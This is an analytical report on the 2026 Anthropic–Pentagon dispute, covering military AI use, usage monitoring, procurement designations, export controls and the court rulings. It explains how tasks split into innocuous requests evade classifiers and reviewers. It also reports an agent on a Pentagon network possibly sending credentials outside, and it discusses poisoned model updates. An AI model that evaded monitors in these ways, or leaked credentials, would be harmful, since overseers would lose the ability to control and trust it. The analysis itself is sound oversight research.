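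The Pentagon's visibility is also limited, because customers cannot fully inspect how any such model reaches its answers. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that at the appeal hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas put aside the worry about a kill switch and said the department would still be left with an unpredictable model. The supplier, meanwhile, cannot see what the customer does with the model's answers.

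### Why one request rarely reveals its purpose

Suppose an office wants to know which people in a city keep meeting each other. It asks a model to convert the dates in two tables to the same format. It then asks for code to match rows that share an identifier, a count of how often each pair of identifiers appears together, and a readable list of the most frequent pairs. A hospital tracing an infection could make the same four requests. The company would have to know where the tables came from and how the list will be used to tell the two cases apart, and the requests don't have to include either fact.

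Targeting can be divided into separate tasks in the same way. A model might translate a message, describe the vehicles in a photograph, rank buildings by recent activity and draft a one-page summary. The request for a summary could be identical whether the reader is planning an evacuation or an air strike. Anthropic's red line on weapons depends on whether a human makes the decision, which happens after the model has finished its work.

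A task can be split across calls to a model without anyone intending to deceive it. Software built around a model often breaks work into small calls because they are easier to check and repeat, and it does some of the steps in ordinary code. In each call, the model receives only the text the software supplies. That text may include a statement of purpose, but the model usually cannot verify it.

A filter that examines a whole session, or months of one account's activity, can detect a pattern that no single request contains. An agent that carries out an entire long task also receives more context than a model answering isolated questions. Both advantages depend on the logs, however, and somebody has to review what the filter finds.

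That review is a lot of work when violations are rare. If 100 in a million requests are prohibited, a filter that catches 95% of prohibited requests and wrongly flags 1% of permitted ones will flag 95 prohibited requests and 9,999 permitted ones. Fewer than one alert in a hundred would be genuine, and a reviewer would need the clearance and the background to identify it. Blocking every flagged request would avoid the review but interrupt thousands of permitted tasks, which a military would not accept.

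The rules are also hard to turn into a filter. "Whole armies of lawyers" are trying to interpret the seemingly simple phrase "illegal surveillance of Americans," Emelia Probasco of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says in Scientific American's *How Anthropic's safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*. A developer would have to choose one interpretation before writing the filter, and the customer might have chosen another.

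### Claude in Venezuela and Iran

US special operations forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's leader, on 3 January 2026. On 13 February the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the military had used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Reuters could not immediately verify the story (*US used Anthropic's Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports*, 2026). According to the text carried by WFMD, Anthropic told Fox News that it could not comment on any specific operation, that all use of Claude must comply with its policies, and that it works closely with its partners to ensure this. Claude's role in the raid remains unconfirmed.

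After the raid, someone at Anthropic contacted Palantir, although accounts of the conversation differ. According to Scientific American, an executive asked whether the forces had used the technology. Daily Sabah's *US reportedly used Anthropic's AI model Claude in Maduro capture* says an employee asked how they had used it. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Cost of Conscience* (2026), citing Axios, describes the contact as an expression of concern. Anthropic disputes that it meant to signal disapproval of any operation. If Scientific American's account is right, Anthropic did not know whether its model had been used in a prominent military operation and had to ask a business partner.

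The government then used the question in its case against Anthropic. Michael's memorandum says the risk had become unacceptable partly because the company's leadership "questioned the use of their technology" during active operations. He later said this referred to an executive's comment to a software vendor. He did not name the operation, but the description fits the Palantir conversation. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop the use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to it.

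A developer that cannot see prompts or risk scores has few ways to check how a customer uses its model other than asking the integrator, and this episode gives other developers a reason not to ask.

The evidence on Iran is stronger, though much of it also comes from unnamed sources. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after Hegseth ordered the department to phase out Claude. In October the Pentagon told the BBC that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", and several people familiar with the matter said the military had still been using Claude in operations against Iran the week before. They included former defence officials and contractors who had worked closely with the Pentagon on AI, and they said Claude was embedded in Palantir's Maven (BBC report, in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*).

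TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a Polish account of the same reporting, adds that analysts use Maven to go through satellite images and drone footage. According to the BBC's sources, data from Maven went to Claude and other language models, which helped identify potential targets and prepare one-page reports for senior officers. The Pentagon has confirmed in a statement that it has stopped using Claude, but not what it had used the model for.

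None of this shows that the military crossed either of Anthropic's red lines. Identifying a potential target is different from attacking it, and Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports that the US military says humans make the final decisions. Peter Asaro, co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, thinks a line drawn at the final decision leaves out important automation earlier in the process. He points to Lavender and Gospel, Israeli systems that reportedly generate very long lists of targets for a human to approve. Such a system automates much of the targeting even though it falls outside the narrow definition of an autonomous weapon.

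How closely people checked Claude's suggestions therefore matters a great deal. The time reviewers spent on each target and the share of suggestions they rejected would be good evidence, but Anthropic cannot collect either figure. The company knew in general terms that the military was still using Claude, since Amodei had offered to keep it available during the transition. Whether it knew which operations Claude supported is unconfirmed. Anthropic declined to comment on the Pentagon's October statement.

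The Pentagon may also have missed what was happening on its own systems. At the end of October, WIRED reported that a contractor's Claude agent had run inside a Pentagon network for two months (covered in Constantin, 2026, *Accenture contractor's Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network*). According to The Geek's Russian-language summary, *Claude Code мог передать данные доступа к системе Пентагона стороннему сайту*, WIRED's sources said an employee of the consulting firm Accenture had connected the system to a personal Claude account. The agent may have sent login details to a high-risk outside website. Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations baseless, but it did not name the investigator. The Pentagon declined to comment.

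If the report is accurate, Anthropic was technically better placed to detect this use than any approved military use, because a personal account normally runs on the commercial service, where the company has working filters. But those filters would have had to detect a defence network from what looked like ordinary coding work.

### How Microsoft found out about Unit 8200

Microsoft's dealings with the Israeli military are the best-documented case of a technology company discovering a forbidden use of its products and acting on it. The case mainly involved Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, but also some AI services.

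In May 2025, after complaints from employees and the public, Microsoft (2025) announced the results of an internal review that included interviews with dozens of employees and fact-finding by an outside firm. The company said it had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms of service or that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It conceded, however, that it could not see how customers use its software on their own servers, or see into the ministry's government cloud, which other providers supported.

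On 6 August the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call reported that the Israeli military had stored the contents of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure. Arab News' *Microsoft to tighten human rights controls following inquiry* describes a system that could collect, play back and analyse millions of calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank. Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, ran the system. Microsoft hired a law firm for a second review and announced on 25 September that it had disabled some of the unit's services.

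In the second review, Microsoft found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's account without reading any of the customer's data. Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had never accessed the ministry's content, because its privacy commitments rule that out in this kind of investigation. He said reviewers had used the company's own business records, including financial statements, emails and internal messages. The evidence they found included information on the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith also credited the newspaper's sources with information that Microsoft could not have obtained itself.

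Microsoft probably already had much of this evidence. It could not tell from storage bills that the files were recordings of phone calls, but once journalists had described the system, it could use the bills to help corroborate their account. An AI developer that sells directly to a customer might similarly check a lead against its records of how much computing the customer uses. Microsoft would have found far less if Unit 8200 had kept the calls on its own servers.

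Microsoft's staff in Israel should have been another source of information. According to Daily Sabah's *Microsoft Israel chief to step down over military surveillance ties*, investigators examined whether local employees had fully informed headquarters about Unit 8200's use of Azure. Ynetnews' *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review* cites people familiar with the inquiry, who said it had also considered conflicts between employees' duties to the company and their support for the military. Several of those managing projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were still reservists. This suggests that a company should be careful about relying on the people closest to a customer to report on it, even though they understand its work best. It does not prove that anyone hid anything.

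The withdrawal covered only specified subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services, and Smith wrote that Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel would continue. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's article, and intelligence sources said that it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to the newspaper, so that plan is unconfirmed. Microsoft stopped its own services from supporting the surveillance, which is all a company's terms can do, but the surveillance may well have continued elsewhere.

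In June 2026 Microsoft said that its findings had not changed and announced stricter reviews before it signs contracts. This is sensible for a company that cannot look at its customers' content, because it can still ask questions and refuse to sell before it signs.

### OpenAI's claim to verify its red lines

OpenAI says that its cloud-only agreement with the Pentagon avoids these problems. It says that running its own classifiers (filters trained to recognise particular kinds of content) will let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed", with security-cleared safety researchers "in the loop".

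In principle, this is a clear improvement on Claude Gov, because OpenAI can run its filters on every request and update them when users find a way round them. OpenAI also complains that other developers had weakened their technical safeguards for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. This is a broadly fair description of Claude Gov, though Claude Gov keeps some of its trained behaviour.

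Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in a message to Anthropic's staff. He was writing about a competitor hours after the government had banned his own company, and he apologised for the message in a statement that Anthropic published the day after the leak. The phrase is too dismissive, because a filter that the supplier controls would stop some careless or blatant misuse, though that is much less than "verify" implies.

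Classifiers can check only the requests and answers that pass through them. They can't show whether a customer's other systems use an answer to direct autonomous weapons, or whether an official really considers an answer before making a high-stakes decision or simply approves it, so OpenAI's bans on these uses are hard to check this way. For mass domestic surveillance, a classifier might recognise a request to profile thousands of named Americans, but it would be much less likely to recognise surveillance in tables of numbered devices. Cloud-only access does not help here, since an agency can split a task into small requests just as easily in the cloud. If an integrator's software sends the requests, OpenAI will have even less context.

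The staff could make up for some of this, because a person who knows the project can ask what a table is for. OpenAI has not explained how many cleared researchers there are, whether they review individual requests or whether they can stop one. "In the loop" could mean that they investigate every serious alert, or that they occasionally advise the department and improve the software. Investigating every serious alert would be real monitoring, although the researchers would still depend on the department for access to the classified network.

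OpenAI's announcement contains no test results either. Outsiders with security clearances could run a useful test by dividing prohibited tasks into ordinary-looking steps, mixing these with routine military work, and counting how many of the tasks OpenAI's classifiers and staff caught. They could publish the detection rate and the number of false alarms without describing the tasks or revealing secrets.

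## How a government can punish a refusal

A government can do far more than a private customer can to punish a company that insists on a red line. Hegseth and other officials met Amodei on 24 February 2026, three days before the deadline for accepting the Pentagon's terms. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), citing people familiar with the meeting, reports that the officials threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and to invoke the Defense Production Act. AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) adds that the company risked losing its contract. By the day of the deadline, the government had apparently dropped the Defense Production Act threat, as Lawfare noted, and chosen the designation and a ban across all federal agencies.

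### Non-renewal and the presidential order

The ordinary response to a supplier's refusal is to let the contract end and buy from someone else. An agency needs no finding of wrongdoing to do this, and nobody outside the agency has to change what they buy. If the government had done only this, Anthropic would have lost at most the $200 million that its 2025 contract allowed the Pentagon to spend. It would have kept its red lines, its civilian government customers and its sales to defence contractors. It would also have had little to challenge, since an agency has no general duty to renew a contract. A supplier can file a bid protest if it thinks the agency ran the next competition unfairly, but winning one would not have made the Pentagon accept Anthropic's exceptions.

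Trump's order of 27 February applied to civilian agencies as well as the Pentagon. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, quotes his instruction to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology", which gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out. The order did not bind private companies, but because it covered use and not just contracts, it also applied to Claude inside products that agencies bought from intermediaries. Few agencies seem to have bought from Anthropic directly. Apart from the Pentagon's award, the Congressional Research Service found only one contract with the company, worth $18,960, on USAspending.gov, the public database of federal spending.

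The president directs the executive branch, so it is hard to argue that he has no power to tell agencies what software to use. Anthropic made that argument and lost, according to Mondaq (2026), although a judge had suspended the order in March on other grounds. A supplier has a better chance if it can show that the president used his power to punish it for its public statements.

### The designations under Section 3252 and Section 4713

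The two statutes behind Hegseth's letters of 3 March both target suppliers whose products might let someone sabotage federal systems, but they differ in whom they cover and how much the supplier can say before the decision.

Section 3252, the U.S. Code's *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*, covers only national security systems, such as those for intelligence, weapons or military command. The defense secretary, or the secretary of an armed service, can use it to exclude a supplier where "an adversary" may sabotage such a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it. The secretary must consult procurement officials, decide in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explain the decision to Congress. The secretary does not have to warn the supplier or hear its side. If the secretary withholds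 the reasons on security grounds, the supplier cannot bring a bid protest.

Until December 2024, the secretary of defense could act under Section 3252 only on a joint recommendation from the under secretary for acquisition and the chief information officer, which in turn needed a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Congress then removed that requirement, so Hegseth had to consult other officials but did not need any of them to agree. Just Security found no public record of the Pentagon having designated a company under Section 3252 before, though the department does not have to disclose its designations.

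Section 4713, in the U.S. Code's title on public contracts, is broader. The head of any executive agency can use it, and it covers almost all information technology, including every type of cloud service. It also covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product, so the agency does not have to show that an adversary is involved. But its procedure is fairer to the supplier. The agency's chief acquisition and information officers must jointly recommend the exclusion, and the supplier has 30 days to answer before the agency decides. The agency must also define the scope of its decision and review it every year. The power is set to expire at the end of 2033.

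If an agency finds an urgent national security interest, it can decide before hearing from the supplier, but it must notify the supplier and consider its response as soon as practicable afterwards. The Pentagon informed Anthropic by letter that the company had already been designated, which Section 4713 allows only under this urgent procedure. The right to reply is much less useful after the decision, because the agency then has to admit a mistake to change course, and customers may already have left.

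Neither statute mentions refusing a contract term. A supplier that openly declines to permit a use is not sabotaging anything, so the Pentagon had to argue that the refusal was evidence of what Anthropic might later do to the model. That argument is easier to make under Section 4713, which requires only a risk from "any person".

Contractors do much of the work of enforcing a designation. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) explains that the Section 3252 designation applies through a contract clause requiring them to "mitigate supply chain risk", and that continuing to use Claude for the contract may breach it. The duties under Section 4713 are more detailed. A contractor must check a federal website for new exclusion orders at least every three months and, if one might affect it, make reasonable inquiries about its own suppliers. It has three business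 days to report any use of a banned product and ten to report how it is responding. It must pass these duties on to its subcontractors, though it can ask for a waiver for a particular programme.

Both designations covered all of Anthropic's products and affiliates, but only in Pentagon procurement. A contractor could still use Claude for its commercial work. But a contractor that uses the same tools for military and civilian customers may find it simpler to drop Claude altogether than to prove that it keeps Claude out of its military work. Anthropic could therefore lose more business than the statutes let the Pentagon take away.

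A supplier has to challenge the two designations separately. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March, one in a federal trial court in California and the other directly in the appeals court in Washington, which is why one designation could be blocked while the other stayed in effect.

### Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings

When Hegseth announced the designation on 27 February, he also declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". This went much further than either statute. Under these terms, a company that made aircraft parts for the Pentagon could not have used Claude to answer emails from airlines. Amazon, which hosted Claude for government users and also did business with the Pentagon, would have had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

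The formal letters that followed four days later were much narrower. Mayer Brown noted that the stated scope of the Pentagon's notice did not include commercial contracts. Mondaq reports that the government later conceded in court that Hegseth had no authority to forbid such dealings. In August a judge struck down his order, which had the weakest legal basis of all the measures against Anthropic.

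The designation still affected what contractors did. Early reports cited by the Congressional Research Service said that some defence contractors had stopped using Claude while others waited to see how the conflict would end. According to Mondaq, companies certified that they did not use Claude, rebuilt internal tools around other models and removed it from work such as proposal drafting and coding. They had good reason to comply with an order they thought unlawful, because replacing one supplier's model costs money but defying the defence secretary could lose a contractor its largest customer. Mayer Brown advised contractors to prepare for instructions about Anthropic even on government contracts that the designation did not cover.

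### What the Defense Production Act could compel

The measures above punish a company for refusing, but it can still refuse. The Defense Production Act might have allowed the government to override Anthropic's refusal. Congress passed the Act in 1950, during the Korean War. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that Title I, which contains the Act's core powers, lets the president make a company fill government orders before other orders. This is the most common use of Title I, but it would not have helped the Pentagon, which already had access to Claude and objected to the terms.

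Title I also lets the president require a company to accept a contract, and lets him allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions he sets. During the Korean War the government used these powers to ration metals such as aluminium and copper. It has barely used the allocation power since, according to James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, so courts have had few chances to decide how far that power goes.

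If the government had ordered Anthropic to supply Claude without its two contractual exceptions, it could have argued that this was the same product on different terms, since the model would not change. Anthropic could have replied that the restrictions were part of what it sold, and that it offered unrestricted Claude to nobody. The difference matters because the regulations let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its usual terms, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks neither side was certain to win, but that the breadth of the allocation power favours the government.

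The government would have had a harder time defending an order to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain requests. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and Baker argues that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant to make companies supply things they do not ordinarily make. The FBI met a similar objection in 2016, when a magistrate judge in New York refused to make Apple help unlock an iPhone. The law in that case gave no express power to compel production, so the government would have had a stronger position against Anthropic. But Anthropic could also have argued that training a model involves editorial choices protected by the First Amendment, a question the courts have not settled.

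The milder order might have been enough for the Pentagon. Anthropic's restrictions on military work were purely contractual, so removing the clauses would have left Claude's trained refusals as the only obstacle.

The government would also have had to justify its need. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) says that Title I requires the president to find first that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Hegseth's claim to have many other vendors would have made such findings awkward to defend.

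Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) reports that some senators agreed with Amodei that the two threats contradicted each other, and called the government's position "incoherent and extreme". Making both threats has some logic, though, because a department that depends on a supplier has more reason to worry about whether that supplier is reliable.

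A company that ignores an order under the Act faces criminal penalties. Its safest course would be to comply under protest and ask a court for an emergency order, which can come within days, but the military might use the model in the way the company forbids before a judge ruled. Rozenshtein points out that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone changed Anthropic's behaviour, but the threat did not change it.

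The government can still threaten to use the Defense Production Act. Most of the Act's powers were due to lapse on 30 September 2026, but the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included an extension in its draft of a stopgap budget law. Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reports that Trump invoked the Act on 22 October to support oil production. In April, a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. Under that bill, a dispute over contract terms would not be enough by itself to invoke Title I, though the president could declare a national emergency first.

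### The export controls of June 2026

In June the government imposed a restriction on Anthropic that cut off far more customers than the procurement measures had. The government gave a security reason, and the evidence does not link the restriction to the dispute over red lines. But a government could use the same power to punish a company for a refusal.

At the start of June, official policy was to rely on cooperation. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. He had declined to sign an earlier version in May, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead, PBS reported. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered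 frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with the government to choose those partners. Agencies had 60 days to set this up.

The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing them. Agencies therefore cannot rely on that section to require a licence, but they keep whatever powers other laws give them.

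Anthropic released two models on 9 June. Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the government. Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards for general use, went to the public. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter. The department can use such a letter to require one company to get an export licence without publishing a general rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. This included foreign persons inside the United States and, as Fortune (2026) noted, Anthropic's own foreign employees.

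The letter's stated reason was that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models, according to a Reuters report relayed in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026). The reported trigger was a US company telling senior officials that researchers could get round the models' safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write working exploits.

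The restriction targeted foreigners, but Anthropic said it could not exclude only them at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, including American customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised developers to consider whether they need controls that establish users' nationality. A company with such controls could have kept serving Americans, but it would have had to collect identity records from every user.

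On 26 June Commerce exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It lifted the requirement for both Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter lifting the requirement.

The evidence fits the security explanation better than retaliation, though retaliation is a reasonable suspicion because Anthropic was suing the government at the time. Another developer, at the government's request, also limited the first release of its new models to trusted partners on 26 June, so officials' concern was not confined to Anthropic. Commerce also lifted the controls while the Pentagon dispute was still going on, which would make little sense if they were meant to make Anthropic give up its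 red lines. These facts do not settle the matter, because the government has not fully explained why it changed its mind, and the Congressional Research Service notes complaints that the process was opaque.

The legal basis for the controls is doubtful. Commerce relied partly on its power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and partly on a rule about military intelligence in listed countries. Mayer Brown says that using these grounds to restrict every foreign person in the world is unprecedented. Commerce had also advised since 2009 that using software remotely is not an export if the user does not receive the underlying technology or source code. Congress is considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors think the department lacks that power now. A Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive,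 arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

Even a legally doubtful order can work if it takes effect at once. Anthropic withdrew both models the day it received the letter, but a court would have needed time to decide whether Commerce could require a licence. For 18 days Anthropic could not offer its newest products to any customer, whereas the designations could affect only its business with customers connected to the Pentagon.

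| Instrument | Trigger | Reach | Legal limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-renewal | The agency prefers other terms or another supplier | One agency's purchases | Few; a supplier can protest an unfair new competition |
| Presidential order, 27 February | The president's decision | All federal agencies, including their use through intermediaries | He may not use it to punish protected speech |
| Section 3252 designation | Risk that an adversary subverts a national security system | Suppliers and subcontractors on covered Pentagon contracts | Written finding that exclusion is necessary and milder measures are not reasonably available; notice to Congress |
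| Section 4713 designation | Risk that any person manipulates information technology | Pentagon procurement in Anthropic's case; any executive agency can use the power | The same written finding, plus 30 days for the supplier to answer, which the agency can postpone if urgent; annual review |
| Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings | His announcement of the designation | All business between military contractors and Anthropic | No statutory authority, as the government conceded |
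| Defense Production Act, Title I (threatened only) | President judges it necessary for national defence | The company itself, which must supply the government | Unclear whether it covers a product the company does not sell |
| Export controls, 12–30 June | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence | Every foreign person; in practice, every customer of the two models | Disputed whether remote access to a model is an export |

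## What the courts have decided

Anthropic had to sue twice because challenges to the two designations go to different courts. A company excluded under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, the law behind Section 4713, can petition the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) within 60 days (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic challenged the Section 3252 designation under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for suing federal agencies, and such cases start in a trial court. It also challenged Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings in that case.

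### The March injunction

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the federal trial court in San Francisco suspended all the measures before her, 27 days after Trump and Hegseth announced them. She reasoned that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it could simply stop using Claude. She called the measures "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Emil Michael called her decision "a disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual errors.

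The injunction only restored the situation as it stood on 27 February. Lin (2026) specified that the Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could move to other developers by lawful means. The government appealed on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency stay. Lin later counted this against the government because it had obeyed the injunction for five months without identifying any harm the injunction caused.

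### Retaliation for speech

On 27 August Lin gave Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims, deciding them without a trial because the parties did not dispute the facts that mattered. Her main finding was that the government had punished the company for its speech. To prove this, a plaintiff must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by showing that it would have done the same without the speech.

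The government argued that the case involved a refusal to accept a contract term, not speech. Lin disagreed, citing Supreme Court rulings that contract negotiations can raise matters of great public concern. Amodei had written an essay on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons in January and discussed them with the New York Times in February. The government did not dispute that its measures would deter others from speaking.

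There was plenty of evidence of motive. In his announcement, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Trump called it a "radical left, woke company". Michael wrote in a four-page memorandum that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes that memorandum as the government's entire rationale.

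It is less certain that Anthropic would have gone unpunished if it had refused quietly. The government said it would have seen the same risk without any public statements. Lin answered that the private talks had been respectful, that the Pentagon had used Claude under these restrictions for two years, and that nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press. She also inferred that accepting the terms would not have spared Anthropic, because a government filing described a fear of secret changes to the model whatever the contract said. This inference is weaker than the rest of her reasoning, because Hegseth's threat before the deadline had presented the refusal as the trigger.

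The way Hegseth imposed the punishment is better evidence. He announced it on social media before the department had written its risk assessment, and he extended it to business unrelated to the military.

Governments have more freedom to respond to speech by their own employees and contractors than to speech by the general public. Courts use the Pickering test, named after a 1968 Supreme Court case, to weigh the speaker's rights against the government's interest in running its operations. Lin held that the test did not apply, because forbidding other companies to deal with Anthropic went far beyond managing a contract. She added that the government would have lost even under the test, since it had banned Claude at agencies with no role in national security. At the hearing, she asked the government's lawyer whether it could lawfully end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president,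 and he would not answer yes or no.

Thayer (2026), who filed a brief for the government in the Washington case, objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer has a point about what the Pentagon may demand from its suppliers, but Lin left it free to stop buying from Anthropic, which would have ended that uncertainty.

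### Due process and the remote-access claim

Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process, the Fifth Amendment right to a fair procedure. When such a claim is based on damage to a company's reputation, the government must also have taken away something to which the company had a legal right. Anthropic met this standard because the government had labelled it a national security risk and taken away its right to compete for federal contracts.

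Lin based this on a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier about Hesai, a company the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. Under that ruling, unless the government can show real urgency, it must notify a company before applying such a label, disclose the unclassified evidence and let the company reply in writing.

A chance for Anthropic to reply would have mattered, because the Pentagon had misunderstood the technology. On 17 March Michael told the court that the interference his memorandum had warned of was reasonably likely. Anthropic answered with sworn statements that it cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model. To change anything, it must train a new model, which the Pentagon tests before installing. The government offered no contrary evidence. A week after his first statement, Michael filed another without the claim about interference, and the government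 later wrote that real-time access was not its "true concern".

The Pentagon's remaining concern was that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version of the model. Lin replied that many suppliers of defence software could do the same and that the Pentagon decides when to install a new model. She found only that the government had produced no evidence that the Pentagon's tests would miss a hidden change, not that the tests would catch every one. A department with such evidence might do better in another case.

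### The designation under Section 3252

The Administrative Procedure Act lets a court set aside an agency's decision if the agency exceeded its powers, skipped required steps or acted without a reasoned basis. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had done all three.

Lin read Section 3252 as aimed at covert acts, but Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She reasoned that, under the government's reading, a supplier could count as a potential adversary of the United States for asking awkward questions or bargaining stubbornly.

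As for the required steps, Hegseth wrote that no milder measure was reasonably available, but neither his decision nor his letters to Congress discussed any. The Pentagon's regulations still required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, although Congress had dropped that requirement from the statute. Michael wrote it instead, while negotiating with the company he was assessing.

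Lin thought the dates suggested that the security reasons were a pretext. Michael's memorandum is dated 2 March, one business day after Hegseth ordered the designation. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Michael had just described Anthropic as hostile and the threat as unacceptable, though he may have thought an acceptable contract would remove the risk.

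### The claim that failed

Lin rejected Anthropic's argument that Trump had no power to order agencies to stop using Claude. Anthropic had cited four procurement statutes in passing, and she held that this did not show that he had exceeded his constitutional authority. The loss made little practical difference, because she had already found that the order was retaliation and that agencies could not lawfully carry it out. She also found that eight agencies besides the Pentagon, including the Treasury and the State Department, had broken the law by cutting Anthropic off under the order. Anthropic lost that claim against five others because they had taken only interim steps.

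According to MeriTalk, the ruling permanently blocks the designation but leaves the Pentagon free to choose another developer. The Pentagon may also end its contracts with Anthropic, as long as it does so lawfully. The ruling protects Anthropic from being punished for its red lines, but it does not require anyone to buy Claude on those terms.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The judges in Washington were less receptive from the start. On 8 April they refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation while they considered the case, but agreed to hear it quickly. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that they weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains vital AI during a war. In the order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*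 (2026), they already described Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the designation.

At the hearing on 19 May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao asked whether the court could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). They had few precedents because agencies have rarely used Section 4713, as the legal blog Notice & Comment points out.

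On 25 September Katsas and Rao ruled for the Pentagon, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the majority relied on the fact that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. They also relied on a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation abroad. They concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work that the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary.

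The judges saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that a supply chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Associated Press, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). This reasoning is sensible because, if software refuses an order in battle, the soldiers relying on it are in the same danger whether a foreign agent or a conscientious company caused the refusal.

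The evidence that Claude would do this to the Pentagon is weaker. The refusals documented in the California case came from the commercial version used at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whereas the two red lines for the Pentagon were only contract terms. Anthropic could build those red lines into a later model, but so could any other developer, since all developers train their models to refuse some requests. The majority's reasoning could therefore apply to any developer that has a contract dispute with the department.

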